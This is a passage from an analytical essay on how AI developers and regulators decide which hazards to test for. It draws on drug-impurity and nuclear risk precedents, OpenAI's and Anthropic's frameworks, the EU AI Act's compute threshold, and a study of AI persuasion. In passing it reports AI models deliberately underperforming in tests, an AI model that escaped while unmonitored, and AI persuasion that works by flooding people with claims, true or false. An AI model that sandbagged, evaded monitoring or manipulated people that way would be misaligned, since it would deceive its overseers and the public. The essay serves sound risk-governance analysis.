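| It causes mutations and cancer | Keeps it below a limit calculated for that chemical |
| It causes mutations, and nobody has tested it for cancer | Keeps it below the general limit |
| The software raises an alert, and nobody has tested it for mutations | Keeps it below the general limit or runs the bacterial test |
| The alert comes from a structure it shares with the drug or a related compound, which tested negative | Treats it as non-mutagenic |
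| Neither program raises an alert, or adequate tests are negative | Treats it as non-mutagenic |

In the row for an untested alert, the drug maker has the same choice that AI developers have after a bad screening result. A negative bacterial test overrides the software's alert.

The general limit is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime. Toxicologists start from the dose at which half of the test animals develop tumours, using the most sensitive species and part of the body. They assume risk is proportional to dose, so they divide the starting dose by 50,000 to reach a risk of 1 in 100,000. This probably overstates the danger, because the body can repair some damage at low doses. The guideline calls the risk figure "highly hypothetical" and puts the likely increase in cancer much lower.

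It also assumes that risk depends on total intake over a lifetime. An intake of 1.5 micrograms a day for 70 years (25,550 days) adds up to about 38 milligrams. Patients who take a drug for a shorter time can therefore have more each day, up to 120 micrograms if treatment lasts less than a month.

The general limit of 1.5 micrograms a day is a bounding estimate, but it does not apply to some chemicals so potent that even this amount could be dangerous. The guideline calls them the "cohort of concern" and names three groups: aflatoxin-like, N-nitroso and alkyl-azoxy compounds. The maker has to work out a separate limit for these, usually a much lower one.

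Because the bacterial test is fairly cheap, companies have been able to check the predictions against its results. *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment*, a white paper written while the guideline was still a draft, compares figures from two surveys of drug companies in the United States and Europe. Most of the companies used a rule-based program as their main method. When it predicted that a chemical would not cause mutations, it was right at least 78% of the time in every company, and often more than 90% of the time once an expert had reviewed the prediction.

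In the worst case, 78% of clearances were right, so about one in five cleared chemicals would have failed the test. Even 78% may be less impressive than it sounds, because the figure depends on how many of the chemicals were mutagenic. If a quarter of them were, a program that cleared everything would have been right 75% of the time. The surveys describe one main program plus expert review, whereas the guideline now requires two programs of different kinds, which should miss fewer mutagenic chemicals. Regulators can tolerate some misses because impurities are present in small amounts and most would do little harm, but neither reason applies to a developer screening an AI model for help with biological weapons.

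### The impurity that nobody screened in valsartan

Valsartan is a common drug for high blood pressure. In July 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced recalls after NDMA, an N-nitroso compound, was found in valsartan from Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese supplier of the active ingredient. The company had changed its manufacturing process in November 2011. In a later warning letter, quoted by BioPharm International, the FDA said the company had "failed to adequately assess the potential formation of mutagenic impurities" when it made the change.

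Tablets of one recalled product contained up to 20.19 micrograms of NDMA, according to the FDA's *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products*. The agency considers 0.096 micrograms a day reasonably safe over a lifetime, so a patient taking one tablet a day got up to 210 times that amount. It estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose for four years, one of them might develop cancer as a result. The guideline's arithmetic gives a similar result. Taking 20.19 micrograms a day for four years gives the same total dose as taking about 1.15 micrograms a day for 70 years, which is 12 times the safe intake. If the safe intake corresponds to a risk of 1 in 100,000, the patient's risk is about 1 in 8,300.

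The prediction software would have flagged NDMA if anyone had entered its structure, because NDMA belongs to one of the three groups that the guideline singles out as most dangerous. But nobody had put it on the list of possible impurities. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, quotes two senior FDA officials as admitting that neither regulators nor industry "fully understood" how NDMA could form in this process. Its formation required a particular combination of chemicals, conditions and production steps, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation*.

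It's hard to say how much of this the company should have foreseen. European inspectors found its risk assessment of the new process unsatisfactory even in the summer of 2018, when the problem was already public, according to RAPS. But the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, did not think the agency had been unaware of the process change, BioPharma Dive reported. Knowing about the change made no difference, because the people reviewing it did not know which reaction to look for.

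The ICH guideline dates from 2014, after the change, and does not apply retrospectively. Its current version requires a new assessment when a manufacturer changes the chemical route, reagents or solvents, but not when it only changes its supplier of raw materials. That exemption looks doubtful after valsartan. In *FDA Statement on the agency's list of known nitrosamine-free valsartan*, Gottlieb warned that contaminated raw materials, especially recycled solvents and catalysts, could also introduce nitrosamines, and he urged manufacturers to check new suppliers.

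### Five conditions for a justified exclusion

These two systems and their failures suggest that an exclusion is justified when five conditions hold: the estimate is bounding, people have validated it on similar cases, the list of pathways to harm is complete enough, the exclusion expires when circumstances change, and an independent reviewer checks a sample of the excluded hazards. AI developers can meet some of these conditions with more effort, but others are difficult to meet because of the nature of AI.

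Drug regulators get a bounding estimate by using data from the most sensitive animal species and assuming that risk is proportional to dose. Nuclear analysts multiply the frequency of an event by the chance that it causes damage, which works because an earthquake is no more likely to happen where a plant is weak. Attackers, by contrast, look for the weak point. Suppose there are ten ways to attack a system, of which nine always fail and one succeeds half the time. An attacker who chooses at random succeeds 5% of the time, but one who knows the system succeeds 50% of the time. A bounding estimate for AI misuse therefore has to assume that the attacker finds the best route. Analysts can make such estimates, but they will often be too high to exclude any hazards.

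The drug rules are strongest on validation, since chemists can test as many cleared chemicals as they like. Validation is much harder for nuclear analysts, who can check only parts of the calculation because nobody can watch a plant for a million years. AI is closer to the nuclear case, because developers know of so few dangerous AI models. They can't fix this shortage through more work, since the number will grow only as more dangerous models appear.

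The assessments for Fukushima and valsartan were both incomplete: TEPCO's simulations left out a stretch of ocean trench, and the drug company's assessment left out a chemical reaction. More careful calculation of the hazards they did include would not have helped. Nuclear analysts reduce this risk by starting from long generic lists of hazards and by walking around the site, but no procedure can prove that a list is complete. The problem is worse for AI because attackers can look for routes that defenders have overlooked, and can change routes when one is closed. OpenAI's list of skills needed for a severe cyber-attack has the same weakness as the Japanese engineers' list of earthquake sources, since both were based on past events.

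An exclusion also needs a date or an event that ends it. The NRC requires owners of newly licensed US reactors to upgrade their risk assessments every four years. Drug makers have to reassess when the manufacturing process changes, but their prediction software changes too. Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues, in *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions*, note that new versions usually appear every year, while a drug takes six or seven years to reach registration, so an early prediction may be several versions out of date by then. AI changes faster than either schedule allows for. OpenAI went from its first precautionary High rating for cyber-attacks to its first Critical rating in about seven months, so a four-year review would be nearly useless. Developers need to tie exclusions to short deadlines and to events, such as a new technique for drawing out a model's abilities.

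The independent check is the only condition that isn't especially hard to meet for AI. After the first valsartan recalls, the FDA tested tablets itself and found problems beyond the original supplier. Tablets from Mylan had no detectable NDMA but contained up to 0.38 micrograms of a related compound, NDEA, about 14 times the intake the FDA considers safe. These tablets came from recalled batches, so they don't show how common such contamination was. The FDA reported that it also sent inspectors to manufacturers unannounced. By 2019 it had cleared 40 medicines after assessing both test results and manufacturing processes.

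A regulator or outside laboratory could likewise run direct tests on some of the AI models that developers have excluded, but a small random sample would reveal little about the miss rate. In the earlier invented example, a screen with 90% sensitivity left 20 dangerous models among 7,860 cleared ones. An auditor that tested 20 of the cleared models at random would have a 95% chance of finding no dangerous ones. The auditor would do better to choose the exclusions with the narrowest margins and repeat the developer's work on them, including trying to draw out the model's full ability and listing the ways the harm could happen.

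## Choosing which hazard categories are examined at all

When a company leaves a hazard category off its list, an outside auditor has no work on that hazard to repeat and can only examine the reasons for leaving it off. OpenAI has published its reasons and the criteria behind them, so its list is a good example of how a company makes this decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set out the company's first list of hazard categories, which included persuasion. A second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it on 15 April 2025 and introduced five criteria for choosing categories. To apply them, OpenAI draws on its own research and on advice from outside experts, industry bodies and the US government, none of whom has a vote. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the risk model for each category. Senior management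 can reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria. The company measures each tracked capability at every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold.

A risk is "plausible" if someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. The pathway doesn't have to be likely, but someone has to have thought of it. The Japanese engineers who omitted the trench off Fukushima from their simulations would have missed it under this criterion too.

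A risk is "measurable" if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A test therefore counts only if its score rises and falls with the danger.

OpenAI defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms through other safety work. Because the definition covers only casualties and economic damage, a foreign government's use of an AI model to swing an election would not qualify unless it led to casualties or economic losses on that scale.

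The harm must also be "net new", meaning nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with tools available without frontier AI, such as those from 2021.

The last criterion is "instantaneous or irremediable". People must feel the harm at once, or it must be inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it. This criterion excludes harms that build up slowly while society still has time to respond. Which harms it excludes depends on how optimistic the assessor is about society's response.

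A risk has to meet all five criteria, so one mistaken judgement is enough to drop a category that belongs on the list. If assessors judged each criterion correctly 95% of the time and their errors were independent, they would keep a category that meets all five only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The errors probably aren't independent in practice, since the same people make all five judgements.

OpenAI also created an intermediate research category for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It promises to develop risk models and tests for these capabilities and to publish summaries where feasible, but not to measure them at every release.

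| Hazard category | Status from April 2025 | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| Cyber-attacks | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, after OpenAI split it from a broader autonomy category | A distinct risk with its own tests |
| Long-range autonomy; autonomous replication | Research | Risk models not mature enough |
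| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Moved to research | Full study requires classified information |
| Persuasion | Removed | Does not fit the criteria |

Two more research categories, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards, concern abilities that could make the other assessments unreliable.

### Why OpenAI moved nuclear risk and removed persuasion

OpenAI gives two reasons for changing how it categorises nuclear weapons. The first is that an AI model's help with public information would not get a builder far, because a weapon also requires fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of expertise, much of it classified. The second is that OpenAI cannot fully study the question outside a classified setting. The physical barriers are evidence that the risk is low, but the lack of security clearance is evidence only that OpenAI is the wrong organisation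 to run the test. OpenAI therefore plans to consult US national security officials. In the meantime, it tests whether its models refuse requests for help with building weapons, which measures a safeguard rather than the models' underlying ability.

With persuasion, OpenAI had less need to argue that the capability was beyond its reach, because it had been grading it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that the company's recent AI models had already risen to "medium" for persuasion when it stopped evaluating the category specifically. (The new version also abolished the "low" and "medium" grades, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work.)

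OpenAI argues that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for showing where AI-generated content came from. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company also addresses these risks by investigating misuse, restricting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and publishing the Model Spec, which describes how its AI models should behave. OpenAI writes that persuasion risks "do not fit" its criteria but doesn't say which one they fail. Severity was probably the main obstacle, because the same sentence refers to OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

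Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society but does not think this excuses OpenAI from assessing the capability. He also put the argument to OpenAI's o3 model. Its response was that the argument is "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that persuasion should be restored at least as a research category. A model's response about its maker's policy carries little weight, but the recommendation is hard to answer. OpenAI created research categories for capabilities that fail the criteria, so failing the criteria cannot explain why persuasion didn't become one.

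OpenAI also seems to hold persuasion to a stricter standard than self-improvement. It tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe consequences that are "hard-to-predict". The harm would come later, through some other capability that had advanced beyond human oversight. Persuasion could also lead to mass casualties indirectly, for example by helping to start a war or keeping people from being vaccinated. OpenAI could reply that self-improvement threatens its ability to manage every other risk. That distinction seems fair and justifies giving self-improvement priority, but it doesn't justify leaving persuasion off both lists.

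AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new structure more sensible than the old one. It mainly criticised the safeguards rather than the list of hazard categories, noting that OpenAI had not specified how confident it needed to be that the safeguards worked.

### The version now in force

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating for cyber-attacks prompted the rewrite. Neither concerns persuasion, so there is no particular reason to expect the rewrite to bring persuasion back.

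The new version does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked the rating to the April 2025 announcement. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows the High and Critical levels still in use on 5 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes new safety reviews and stricter isolation during training but does not announce a new edition. The April 2025 criteria, including the removal of persuasion, therefore appear to remain in force.

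That is later than OpenAI intended. In the April 2025 text, it expected to update the framework again before any of its AI models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached one before that update.

The Hugging Face incident also bears on one of the research categories, long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyber-attack, without a human directing it. In 2025 OpenAI considered the risk models for this too immature for tracking, and the incident happened fifteen months later. According to Constantin, OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped AI model could do and so was not running monitoring on it. The incident fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and cyber capability was already a tracked category, so tracking autonomy as well might not have prevented it. But a risk model can be immature because the people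 writing it lack experience, and they may get that experience from an accident.

### The European list

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, takes some of this choice away from companies. Providers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Some chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models, but the rules on choosing risks are in the Safety and Security chapter, which covers only the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk.

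Signatories with such AI models arrive at their list of risks in two ways. Under Measure 2.1 they follow a structured process, in which they compile possible risks from the broad types in Appendix 1, such as risks to public health, public security or fundamental rights. They then consider the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. This part resembles OpenAI's procedure and leaves the company similar room for judgement. But the Code also specifies four risks that signatories must always analyse, whatever the process turns up:

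- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over an AI model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, the Code made a closely related category, harmful manipulation, compulsory for these signatories. The two differ because persuasion is an ability with many honest uses, while harmful manipulation is something people do with it. But a company can hardly assess harmful manipulation without studying persuasion. The Code also lists nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI had just moved to research.

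OpenAI responded with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations under European and Californian law and lists all four of the Code's risks. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026 and described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The company therefore works from two lists, one its own and one shaped by law, with different definitions of serious harm. The legal definition includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are lower than those in OpenAI's own list, by a factor of dozens for deaths and more than a hundred for financial damage.

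For three of the four risks, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and describes three tiers of capability. The weapons tiers cover only biological and chemical weapons. For nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI repeats its explanation from 2025. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI sets no tiers. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, may deal with these risks better than testing before release.

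A compulsory category therefore does not guarantee a test, but it does oblige the company to explain publicly what it does instead. Anyone can now read that OpenAI has no threshold for manipulation. In the earlier example of Alder, whose maker had left manipulation off its list, a reader of the release report would not have learned even that. However, a list fixed by regulators may go out of date. The Code's open-ended process is supposed to catch new risks, but it again relies on the company to assess itself.

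OpenAI's explanation also changed somewhat between the two documents. In 2025 it wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, and in 2026 it emphasised that its methods for assessing manipulation were at an early stage. In both documents it preferred solutions other than testing individual AI models.

### Hazards that nobody can measure yet

The "measurable" criterion allows a developer to leave out a hazard because the science is immature, even if the danger is large. It is the only one of the five criteria that describes the assessors rather than the harm. Nuclear risk is the clearest example, since a government laboratory could measure what OpenAI cannot, and the same hazard would then meet the criterion.

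There is a reasonable case for not setting a capability threshold for a hazard that nobody can measure. A threshold is meant to trigger action, which it cannot do if nobody can tell whether an AI model has crossed it. A company that sets one anyway will probably rely on a poor substitute test. If the test is too lenient, the company will report a meaningless clean result, which readers may find more reassuring than an admitted gap. If it is too strict, the company will delay useful AI models for no benefit. Either way, the test will use up testers' limited time, leaving less for biology or cyber-attacks. On this view, companies should respond to an unmeasurable hazard with research, as OpenAI's intermediate status provides for.

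This defence justifies not running a test. It doesn't justify treating the hazard as absent. If no informative test exists, the developer can still choose between excluding the hazard and assuming the worst, and the safeguards are worth having when

chance of danger × loss × share of the loss the safeguards would avert > cost of the safeguards.

This inequality does not depend on whether anyone can measure the capability. Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and safeguards would avert 30% of the expected loss. The safeguards are worth $30 million, so if they cost $5 million, the developer should adopt them without waiting for a test. But the 1% is a guess, and without measurements the developer would have to apply the same safeguards to a weak AI model as to a strong one, with no evidence of when it could stop.

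OpenAI sometimes reasons this way. It cannot reliably tell whether an AI model is deliberately underperforming in tests, and one of its proposed responses is to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. Its safeguards on persuasion, such as the restrictions on political campaigning, also do not depend on a test score. However, nothing makes those safeguards stricter as AI models become more persuasive.

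The criterion can also be self-reinforcing. Companies develop good tests for the categories they track, because they need results at every release, and have much less reason to invest in a category they have dropped. Persuasion is a partial exception, because a government institute and several universities took up the work.

### How persuasive AI models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the study and employs several of the researchers. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

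In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group.

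The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some of them were very good. One group was the top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. A second group was debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The third group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in these three groups could win up to £1,000.

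| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The last two columns add up to about 13 points for the AI models in every row. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

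Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still about 4 points more persuasive.

Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed worked much better, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number closely predicted persuasive effect. Participants were largely unable to tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally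 associated with persuasion.

The chat software may have exaggerated the AI's advantage over human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared arguments, which might narrow the gap because the AI's advantage came from volume.

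The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their proposals, five to ten months after the conversation. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

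### Whether the evidence undermines the removal

OpenAI removed persuasion from its hazard categories before these experiments began, so it could not have considered their results. The results now make it hard to argue that persuasive ability can't be measured, because the researchers detected differences of a few points between groups and traced most of the AI's advantage to a specific cause. The four experiments took about seven months, so a developer couldn't run them all for each release, but it could repeat the basic comparison on selected AI models.

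Under OpenAI's criterion, however, a measure of ability must also track severe harm, and the experiments provide little evidence that it does. Participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, and their most consequential action was giving away part of a pound. Zvi recalls that the first version of OpenAI's framework reserved the Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. An AI model that wins over 48% of opponents on a policy question is well short of that level.

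The decay of the effect supports OpenAI up to a point, since an influence that mostly disappears within months is not irremediable. But elections happen on a particular day. If a campaign held one such conversation with a tenth of voters just before a vote, the average attitude would move by about 1.3 points at the time and by about 0.2 points ten months later. The later figure would be no comfort to the loser. (Attitude points are not votes, and few voters would sit through a 14-minute political chat, so the real effect would probably be smaller. The opposing campaign could also use an AI model.)

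The findings are a problem for a developer that wants to use persuasion tests to screen releases. If the advantage comes from producing many claims quickly, any fluent AI model may have much of it, and a test might not separate dangerous releases from harmless ones. That supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring how people use its products. Its other main safeguard, the Model Spec, depends on the AI models following it. OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026 and included human agency among its five core values, but conceded that its AI models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

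Companies monitor for misuse by their customers, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply persuasive AI models could also gain influence, since they decide which positions the models will argue for. A company's own monitoring is unlikely to expose this influence. Outside testers could detect it by checking whether a model argues equally well for both sides of the same question.

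## Screening by training compute

The easiest way for a developer to screen the hazard categories on its list is to set a cut-off for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Regulators can apply the same screen to a whole industry, as the European Union does.

### Why compute is the first filter

NVIDIA's A100, a processor used for training AI models, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would keep about 53,000 of them busy for a week, even at full speed throughout. Nobody starts such a run without planning it, so the developer knows roughly how much compute an AI model will use before training begins. For most language models, a common approximation is

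training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the AI model and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training text. An AI model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under 10²⁵.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider compute the best first filter available. A regulator can use it before there is an AI model to test, and the companies that rent out processors could confirm the amount used without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because using less of it usually makes the AI model worse, whereas a developer can train a model to do badly on a benchmark while keeping its abilities. Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million,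 excluding staff and earlier experiments, so a cut-off at that level exempts most small firms and universities.

Training compute is linked to danger indirectly. More compute reliably lowers an AI model's loss, a measure of the errors in its predictions. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability, which tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect, so compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". For example, abilities can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when their scores jumped. A developer could have predicted the loss accurately without predicting this jump.

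### How the European Union uses the screen

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Training compute therefore largely determines which signatories of the Code of Practice have to analyse the Code's four compulsory risks, which include harmful manipulation.

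The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act provides a way to correct each error. A provider can try to show that its AI model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold, and can stop the extra assessments if it succeeds. The Commission can also designate an AI model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its training data and number of users. But someone first has to notice that model, and its provider has no duty to run the tests that would draw attention to it.

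The United States briefly had a higher threshold than the European Union's 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of red-teaming, but President Trump revoked it on taking office. The American threshold was written for future AI models, while the European one already covered the most advanced existing ones. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported an AI model above 10²⁶. One had reported crossing 10²⁵, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and a few others above that level too.

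### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic used compute to decide when an earlier assessment no longer covered a new AI model. Its measure was effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms since a reference date. If a new model used twice as much training compute as an older one, and better algorithms made each operation three times as useful, the new model's effective compute would be six times the older one's.

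The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and in software tools. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced staff to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the change, considers the new rule weaker because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an AI model had reached the compute or time limit. The critique favours a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

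Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff screened each AI model by comparing it with the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. They ran a new assessment if automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one. Otherwise, in the policy's words, "no further testing is necessary".

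Measuring from the last full assessment was sensible because small increases in compute add up. Suppose four AI models follow a fully assessed one, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. Although no single increase reaches the fourfold threshold, the fourth model has about five times the effective compute of the assessed one, so it triggers a new assessment.

The rule was safe only if that earlier AI model was more than a fourfold step below the capability threshold. Anthropic recognised this, so it allowed the officer to set a smaller step for an AI model only just below the threshold. Anthropic also called the calculation of effective compute an open research question, and it counted the six months by the calendar because it could not measure the improvements themselves. Heim and Koessler add that effective compute loses the main advantage of ordinary compute, since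 a developer can calculate it only after training an AI model and measuring its performance. They recommend it for use inside companies but not for regulators.

The fourfold rule no longer appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed AI models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed, a phrase which the policy does not define numerically. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The original rule's tests during training could have helped to catch such changes.

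The fourfold rule sets when to repeat a test, so it is much less useful if the test can no longer rule out a hazard. Anthropic's announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) describes this problem with testing, though it does not discuss the rule. Anthropic's AI models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies had not settled the question either, partly because stronger AI models were available by the time the studies finished.

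GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The fourfold rule also relied on self-reporting, because outsiders could not measure Anthropic's effective compute, but it did commit the company to a number.

### How quickly a compute cut-off goes out of date

A compute cut-off catches every dangerous AI model only if the dangerous capability requires a minimum amount of training compute and the cut-off is no higher than that minimum. Nobody had measured such a minimum when regulators chose their cut-offs. According to Heim and Koessler, regulators impose requirements on models above the cut-off because those models might pose a high risk, without being sure that they do.

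Even a correct compute threshold would become outdated, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, an ability that once took C operations takes C/gᵗ after t years. For example, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations would take 10²⁵/27, or about 3.7 × 10²³, after three years of threefold annual improvement, and 10²⁵/216, or about 4.6 × 10²², after three years of sixfold annual improvement.

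The same rates determine how soon a developer would have reached Anthropic's old trigger. A developer that kept its training compute constant would reach a fourfold gain after (log 4)/(log g) years. The last column of the table assumes that training compute also grows fourfold a year, which Heim and Koessler give as the trend since 2010.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Operations needed after three years for what took 10²⁵ | Time to a fourfold gain, constant compute | Time to a fourfold gain, growing compute |
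|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6.3 × 10²³ | 18 months | 7 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 15 months | 7 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 9 months | 5 months |

If compute had stayed constant, the six-month limit would always have come first. With compute growing at its historical rate, both limits would have been reached at about the same time, so elapsed time was a fair substitute for a measurement that Anthropic found difficult.

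The first row comes from an estimate, cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. All such rates are uncertain, and the differences between them compound. After three years, the compute requirement is eight times lower at the sixfold rate than at the threefold rate. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found only a few studies of the question and no agreement on which kind of performance to hold constant. Loss is convenient to measure because it changes smoothly with compute, but it is a poor guide to what an AI model can do in the world. Scores on dangerous tasks are more relevant but harder to predict. The estimated rate also depends on whether researchers include gains from fine-tuning and better prompts. An average rate for language models may not hold for a particular ability, such as planning a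 cyber-attack.

A regulator can keep the cut-off valid for longer by setting it below the estimated minimum. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten. That would absorb about 25 months of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate, or 15 months at the sixfold rate. However, they proposed the buffer to cover future improvements in techniques applied after the main training run, and they report that existing techniques of that kind can already match the effect of up to 5 to 20 times the training compute. Further gains of that size could use up the whole buffer even if algorithms did not improve.

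CSET gives 10²³ training operations as the level above which an AI model counts as general-purpose under the EU AI Act. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that first appears at 10²⁵ operations could be built into models that barely count as general-purpose after about four years. At a sixfold rate, this would take about two and a half years.

The Commission can change the threshold, but it is not obvious whether it should raise or lower it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced AI models, whose training compute keeps rising, which suggests that the threshold should rise too. If the aim is to catch models with a fixed level of ability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler point out that it may not have to fall at the same pace, because society may learn to defend itself against abilities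 that were once dangerous. Lowering it would also bring in more and more small developers. The threshold had not changed as of April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gave it as 10²⁵ and described it as static.

A regulator might not notice when the cut-off has gone out of date, since developers have no duty to test the AI models below it. The screen could flag every dangerous AI model at first but miss most dangerous models a few years later.

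### AI models that the filter misses

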